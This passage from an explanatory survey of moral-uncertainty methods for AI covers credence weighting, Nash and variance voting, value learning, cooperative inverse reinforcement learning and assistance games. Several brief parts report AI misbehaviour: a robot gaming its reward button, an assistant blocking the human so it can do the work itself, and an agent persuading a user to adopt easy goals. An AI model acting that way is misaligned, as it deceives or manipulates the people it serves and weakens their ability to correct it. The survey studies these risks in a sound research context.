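The experiment example also depends on comparing a penalty of 100 under one utility function with a benefit of 10,000 under another. Multiplying all the numbers in a utility function by ten doesn't change how it ranks actions and gambles, but it does change how much the function counts in an average with others. If the reward for killing when killing is right were 0.3 instead of 3, each candidate function would still rank the actions as before, but an agent that considered the functions equally likely and could not ask would bake a cake.

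Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, studied this problem with versions of the trolley problem on a small grid. A runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent diverts it towards one bystander. Under their utilitarian theory, each person harmed counts as −1, so diverting is worth −1 and doing nothing is worth −X. Under their deontological theory, which is based on rules about actions, only harm that the agent causes counts, so diverting is worth −1 and doing nothing is worth 0.

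The simplest approach is to weight each theory's score by the agent's *credence* (its degree of belief in the theory) and add the results. With equal credence, the agent diverts the trolley if X is more than 2. Ecoffet and Lehman then changed the deontological penalty from −1 to −10, which expresses the same preferences in different units. This raises the threshold to 11, so the agent lets the trolley hit ten people. They argue that no fact determines which scale is correct.

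They therefore tried voting methods, which are meant to give each theory influence in proportion to its credence, regardless of the units it uses. In *Nash voting*, a separately trained program represents each theory and spends a fixed budget of votes for or against actions. In the basic trolley problem, both programs spent their whole budgets on their preferred action, so the theory with more credence won regardless of how many people were on the track. In another version, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing. Diverting ranked second under both theories, but Nash voting almost never selected it.

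*Variance voting* divides each theory's scores by a measure of how much they usually vary between actions, then weights them by credence. It found the compromise, and changing the units made no difference. But when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that both theories ranked last, the agent in many cases switched from diverting the trolley to doing nothing, even though it never took the new action. The addition had greatly increased the spread of the utilitarian scores, so utilitarianism had less influence on the choice between the other actions.

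Some flaw of this kind is unavoidable. A theorem of the economist Kenneth Arrow implies that if a deterministic voting method ignores irrelevant options and never picks an action when every theory prefers another, it must always follow the same theory. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that methods which avoid comparing theories, including variance normalisation, can also prescribe a series of choices that is worse in expectation according to every theory the agent finds at all credible.

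Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, question whether unanimity among theories should always settle a decision. They argue that a theory's weight should depend on circumstances. For example, a theory that judges actions by their consequences assumes that the agent can predict them, but often the agent can't. When they include such factors, the combined judgement can go against a preference that all the theories share. They explain this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

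In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025) rank moral theories, allowing ties, instead of putting them on a common scale. They also doubt that a single scale works within one theory. If an injury scores −10 and a death −100, ten injuries are as bad as a death, which they think most people would reject. Their planner assesses each possible outcome of a plan as if it had already happened. It counts an objection if the outcome violates a moral theory, another plan could have avoided the violation, and the chosen plan made the violation more likely. It then picks the plan least likely to end in an outcome open to objection.

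In their test case, Hal has diabetes and has lost his insulin. He can wait two hours for a delivery, with a 60% chance of dying each hour, or steal insulin from his neighbour Carla. If he steals it, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies, and a 10% chance that both die. If each death counts as −10, stealing has an expected value of −5 and waiting has an expected value of −8.4.

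When Kolker and colleagues count objections from both utilitarianism and a duty not to steal, waiting is open to objection with probability 0.84, because Hal might die, and stealing with probability 1, because every outcome involves theft. The planner therefore selects waiting, and would do so even if the score for a death were −1,000 instead of −10. The result no longer depends on units, but a certain theft can now outweigh a probable death. Someone could rank utilitarianism above the duty, but would then be comparing the theories by hand.

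Neither approach replaces what Abel and colleagues' model does. Ecoffet and Lehman keep the credences fixed while the agent acts, so their agent can balance theories but has no reason to ask which one is right. They leave the question of how an agent could revise its credences from experience to future research.

### Whose preference counts

In the Burning Room, the "ethical" fact the robot needs to learn is one person's preference. If the object is a pet, the pet's interest in surviving counts only through the rewards, and how much the robot's safety matters by comparison depends only on the owner's view. Knoks and Slavkovik distinguish moral standards from prudential ones, which concern an individual's own interests. By that distinction, the robot's question looks more prudential than moral.

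Who should teach the agent is an open problem. Abel and colleagues note that an agent may apply what it learns in one situation to another, so a teacher's influence can extend well beyond the original question. They suggest two arrangements. In the first, one person teaches the agent and takes responsibility for what it does. This makes it clear whom to ask and whom to blame, but the agent inherits that person's prejudices and mistakes. In the second, the agent takes a utilitarian view, learning what each person prefers and maximising some combination of those preferences.

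The second arrangement brings back the problem of scale, this time between people. Suppose the robot gives equal weight to two owners, one who prefers the robot and one who prefers the object. If the object survives the robot's loss, the short route in a fire is worth 1.25 on average and the long route 5.2. The figures are the same for a single owner who is equally likely to have either preference, but with two owners asking is useless because the robot already knows both answers. The owner who prefers the object could make the short route win by exaggerating, for example by reporting numbers eight times as large.

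The later proposals also leave the choice to people outside the model. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that credences could come from the designer's beliefs or from a survey of the people concerned. Kolker and colleagues leave the choice of theories to whoever must approve the system, who may be its owners, regulators or the people it affects. Van Otterlo proposes starting from the codes of ethics that professions such as archivists have agreed on and published, then using data to fill in details. Such a code carries more authority than one owner's answer, but many professions have several, and their wording is often too vague to translate directly into rewards.

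## Value learning, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and later work

In the Burning Room, the owner's answer is evidence about what the robot should do. Most reinforcement learning agents learn from a reward signal instead, and the best-known objections to using reinforcement learning for ethics concern that signal. Abel and colleagues reply to two of these objections, one from Nick Bostrom and one from Daniel Dewey.

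### Rewards and evidence about rewards

Abel and colleagues answer Bostrom's worry about reward tampering by pointing to agents that know their reward function. They say these agents resemble the utility maximiser that Bostrom suggested as a possible solution, so their reply accepts most of his argument and classes his remedy as a form of reinforcement learning. The reply does not solve the problem for agents that try to maximise the rewards they receive, and Abel and colleagues acknowledge that such agents are common in reinforcement learning research.

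Their own agent could still be misled by its evidence. Suppose a person presses a green button when a household robot does well, and the robot can reach the button too. An agent rewarded for every press will keep pressing it. The POMDP agent treats a press only as evidence, so if its observation function makes its own presses uninformative, it gains nothing from them. But if the designers assumed that a press is nine times as likely when tidying is right as when it is wrong, no matter who presses, a robot starting from even odds would be 90% sure that tidying is right after pressing the button once, and almost 99% sure after pressing it twice. The robot would have a mistaken belief rather than a motive to collect reward, but its owner might not notice the difference.

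Dewey objected in 2011 that reinforcement learning agents would often work against people because they maximise reward rather than pursue people's goals. Abel and colleagues agree that aligning an agent's goals with people's is an open problem but do not think it insurmountable. They do not mention Dewey's proposed solution, the *value learner*, an agent that starts out unsure of its utility function and learns about it from experience.

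*Value learners & wireheading* explains how the agent chooses. It considers every possible future history of its actions and observations, and weights each utility function by how probable that function would be given the history. In symbols, it picks the action a that maximises

Σ_h P(h | a) Σ_u u(h) P(u | h)

Here h is a complete history and u is a candidate utility function. If utility depends only on what the agent does and observes, the expected reward in Abel and colleagues' POMDP is the same sum. Their model also requires P(u | h) to follow by Bayes' rule from the initial belief and the observation function. Dewey lets the designers choose P(u | h), and they could choose a rule that the agent can rig. The POMDP is therefore a special case of value learning, and the agent cannot rig it if the true objective is fixed. Armstrong's formula has the same form, with worlds in place of histories.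 He cites Dewey's proposal and compares it to the way children learn values.

David Abel has since questioned the wider framework in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024), which criticises the field for modelling environments rather than agents, treating learning as finding a solution rather than adapting, and assuming that every goal amounts to maximising a reward. All three criticisms apply to the 2016 model, which places ethics in the environment, defines ideal behaviour as the solution to a POMDP, and expresses what is right as a reward.

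### Evidence from behaviour, feedback and language

Abel and colleagues suggest filling in the observation function with methods from three lines of research, all of which MacGlashan and Littman had worked on.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses people's behaviour. A common version assumes that people usually choose well but sometimes make mistakes, so that

P(a | u) ∝ exp(β Q_u(a))

Here Q_u(a) is how good action a is according to u, and β (beta) is how reliably the person picks the better action. Suppose a guest's favourite drink is worth 2 more to them than the alternative, and a robot starts with a 50% probability that the favourite is tea and 50% that it is coffee. With β = 1, seeing the guest choose tea once raises the robot's probability for tea to 88%. With β = 0, the robot treats people's choices as random, so it learns nothing from them.

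The second source is feedback from a trainer, such as praise. The agent treats this feedback as a clue to the utility function rather than as utility itself, which keeps the green button from becoming a goal. The third source is language. A program learns which reward function an English command refers to. Abel and colleagues use none of these methods in their two dilemmas. They describe the "ask" action as an abstraction of the real problem of communicating values.

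### A human who teaches

In June 2016, four months after the Phoenix workshop, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published a closely related model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which does not cite the Brown paper. In their game, called CIRL, a human and a robot both receive the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). Here s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are their respective actions, and θ (theta) is a fixed parameter that describes what the human wants. Only the human can see θ.

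θ plays the same part as the ethical utility function. In both models the objective stays fixed while the robot's belief about it changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain why with an example: a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should not start to want coffee itself. It should want the person to get what they want.

The Brown model treats the person as part of the environment, as does a "hidden-goal" model that Fern and colleagues published in 2014. In CIRL, the person is a player who knows that the robot is learning and so has a reason to teach it. CIRL also assumes that the person knows the objective exactly. The Brown model allows for an ethical truth that nobody knows, although its two dilemmas don't use this possibility.

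Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to show the value of teaching. A human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. A human "expert" who ignores the robot makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. If the human makes two staples, θ is therefore 0.25 on average, and the robot infers that the human strongly prefers staples.

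If θ is 0.49, the human does much better by sending a different message:

| Human makes | Value | Robot then makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

The human gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. In general, making one of each leads to a total of 51, and making two staples leads to 92(1 − θ). These are equal when θ = 41/92, about 0.446. By symmetry, a teaching human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. Over all values of θ, teaching raises the expected total only from 69 to about 69.3, because θ falls in that range just 11% of the time.

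Teaching matters more when a misunderstanding would ruin the task. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) describes a human who wants either a sandwich or soup and can show which only by preparing ingredients. Both meals need bread and meat, but only soup needs tomatoes, so a human who wants soup starts with tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich waits. Waiting would waste a turn for someone cooking alone, but here the robot can infer from it that the human doesn't want soup. In simulations with several recipes at most, this strategy always produced the right meal, while the standard IRL approach failed up to half the time.

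The Brown model can represent such a human if the designers already know how the human will behave. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, cite a 2020 result by Shah and colleagues that finding the robot's best response to a fixed human policy is equivalent to solving a POMDP. The human's policy then supplies the observation function. The Brown model therefore covers the robot's side of a CIRL game but does not determine how the human should teach.

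If designers assume that people are not trying to teach a robot through their actions, people may be unable to correct it. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, consider a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, the only good move for shape A is to place a block at the side, while either the side or the top works for shape B. If the robot gives shape A a probability of b, seeing the person choose the side raises it only to 2b/(1 + b). A probability of 25% rises to 40%, so the robot carries on with shape B. Placing the block on top doesn't help either, because the robot then adds the side block and completes shape B. Whenever b is below one third, a person who wants shape A cannot stop the robot from building shape B.

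A robot that expects the person to be teaching can take the side move as a clear signal for shape A. Other researchers worry that such a robot will misread people who aren't teaching. Lazarski and Fisac reply that the robot gives people more control over the outcome, whether or not its assumption is accurate. Malik and colleagues found that simulated teams prepared the right meal more than 90% of the time when the human taught, about 70% when the human did not, and about 40% when the human also made mistakes. In a pilot study with real people, they found encouraging but very preliminary signs that people do teach.

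CIRL leaves much of the game theory open. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate the best pair of policies as if the human and the robot could agree on them in advance, but acknowledge that this is clearly infeasible in reality. Without such an agreement, each player might follow a different pair if several are equally good. CIRL also includes only one human, and they suggest extending it to several people with competing objectives. The owners' incentive to exaggerate in the Burning Room would then return. CIRL also doesn't resolve Abel and colleagues' worry about other agents who act unethically, because the robot's objective is whatever the human wants.

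### The cost of an ideal agent

The full CIRL game also reduces to a POMDP. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this POMDP needs only |S| · |Θ| hidden states, where |S| is the number of world states and |Θ| the number of possible values of θ. The Brown model needs the same number if every utility function can occur with every world state. The proof uses a coordinator who cannot see θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to each value of θ.

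The number of possible rules grows quickly. With three actions for each player and ten values of θ, the coordinator has 3¹⁰ × 3 = 177,147 rules to choose from at every step. Malik and colleagues avoid searching through them all by calculating the human's best action directly from the robot's plan. In a cooking problem with three recipes, this cut the solution time from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four recipes, the older method ran out of memory.

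Even with faster methods, POMDPs remain hard to solve in general. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, cites the Brown paper and describes two cases. If the number of steps is unlimited, finding an optimal policy is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can do it for every problem. If the number of steps is limited, an algorithm exists, but the problem is PSPACE-complete. This makes it one of the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and no known method is fast in every case.

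The number of possible plans grows quickly with the number of steps. The Burning Room has three actions and three possible observations, and a plan must specify an action after every sequence of observations. There are 3 possible plans for one step, 81 for two, about 1.6 million for three and 12 quintillion for four. Good algorithms discard most of these without checking them, but still take far too long on some problems.

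Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, and that consequentialism, which judges actions by their outcomes, may work better as an ideal than as a way to make decisions. Rules can take much less computation to apply. Stenseke cites a study by Lindner and colleagues in which the time needed to check a plan against certain duties grew in proportion to the size of the problem, while checking it against utilitarianism was PSPACE-complete. But rules save effort only if someone has already worked out which rules give good results, and in which situations.

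Abel and colleagues hope for approximate methods that guarantee an agent will never stray too far from the ideal, but such guarantees are not always available. Stenseke describes a kindergarten manager with more children than babysitters, who must decide which children to watch while the others misbehave. For the general version of this problem, even finding an approximately optimal policy is PSPACE-hard. This is a worst-case result, though, and Stenseke notes that designers can make particular problems much easier by simplifying them or using what they already know.

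### Assistance games at a larger scale

Laidlaw and colleagues tested how well approximation scales in *assistance games*, the broader family that includes CIRL. Earlier experiments had fewer than 20 possible goals. In theirs, an assistant helps a person build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. Each correct block change earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1.

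Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that improves a policy by trial and error. The assistant learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, and the shared score also depended on what the human did, so it was hard to learn from the score which of the assistant's actions had helped. Even the best variant built only 7% of the house. Some variants rewarded the assistant only for its own actions, which the researchers warn could be dangerous because such an assistant might stop the human from building in order to do the work itself.

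Their new method, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from acting on it. A neural network predicts what the finished house will look like and what the human will do next, and a search procedure uses these predictions to compare possible actions. This assistant built 27% of the house, and the simulated human needed 158 actions instead of 200.

People who built houses with the AssistanceZero assistant needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. When a person removed one or two wrong blocks, the assistant often removed similar mistakes elsewhere.

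The experiment also tested the assumption, used in many IRL methods, that people act almost optimally. A simulated human built on that assumption finished 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. A model that combined planning with imitation of recorded players finished 44%, and Laidlaw and colleagues used it to train their final assistant. An observation function for ethical learning would need similar checks against real behaviour, which would be harder because nobody has a specification of the right answer.

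*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) studies a simpler kind of assistance game, in which the human and the assistant play many short rounds. In each round, the human sees a preference, which may differ from the last one, and acts. The assistant sees only that action and responds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms that in the long run earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a huge class of problems that researchers believe are hard.

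The problem is difficult because the two players have to agree on what response each human action should call for. If the human's policy is fixed and known, as in the Brown model, the assistant can find its best response to each action in a single round by averaging. The limit therefore does not carry over directly to Cake or Death or the Burning Room. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open the case of long interactions in which the preference stays the same.

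*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) drops the fixed list of possible objectives and treats the hidden parameter as a set of goals in ordinary language that can change during a conversation. A shopper might start with "buy cake ingredients", then specify a vanilla cake for 12, and later rule out dairy. A language model proposes possible goals, removes unlikely ones and compares the rest in pairs to estimate how probable each is.

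This partly addresses the Brown model's requirement that designers specify every candidate in advance. On 30 multiple-choice questions, the pairwise method always identified the right goal when that goal was among the 20 candidates. When the language model had to generate the candidates, the method was right only 33% of the time, about the same as simpler methods. In shopping, household and coding tasks, at least one version of the system matched or beat systems that did not track goals, though other language models did most of the judging.

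Letting goals change also removes the protection that a fixed objective gave against the agent influencing those goals. Ma and colleagues define the reward as the number of current goals the agent has satisfied. An agent that maximised this number perfectly could increase its reward by persuading the shopper to adopt extra goals that are easy to satisfy.

### Reception in machine ethics

Researchers who work on assistance games generally trace the idea to CIRL and to Fern and colleagues' hidden-goal model, not to Abel, MacGlashan and Littman's paper. Few researchers in machine ethics have adopted the POMDP approach. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024), a review of research published before January 2024, lists 13 papers that use multi-objective reinforcement learning and only two that use POMDPs. It names Armstrong's 2015 paper as an early contribution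 but does not cite Abel, MacGlashan and Littman.

The omission may partly reflect how they searched, since their seven databases did not include the library of the AAAI, which hosted the 2016 workshop. But the small number of POMDP papers suggests that most of the field took a different approach. In multi-objective work, designers typically add a reward for ethical behaviour to the reward for the agent's main task. The agent learns to balance the two, but the designers have already decided what counts as ethical. Vishwanath and colleagues found that many papers do not say whose ethics the agent is meant to follow, and they urge researchers to state their assumptions. Marija Slavkovik, one of the review's authors, did later discuss the Brown model in the 2026 critique of Cake or Death written with Aleks Knoks.
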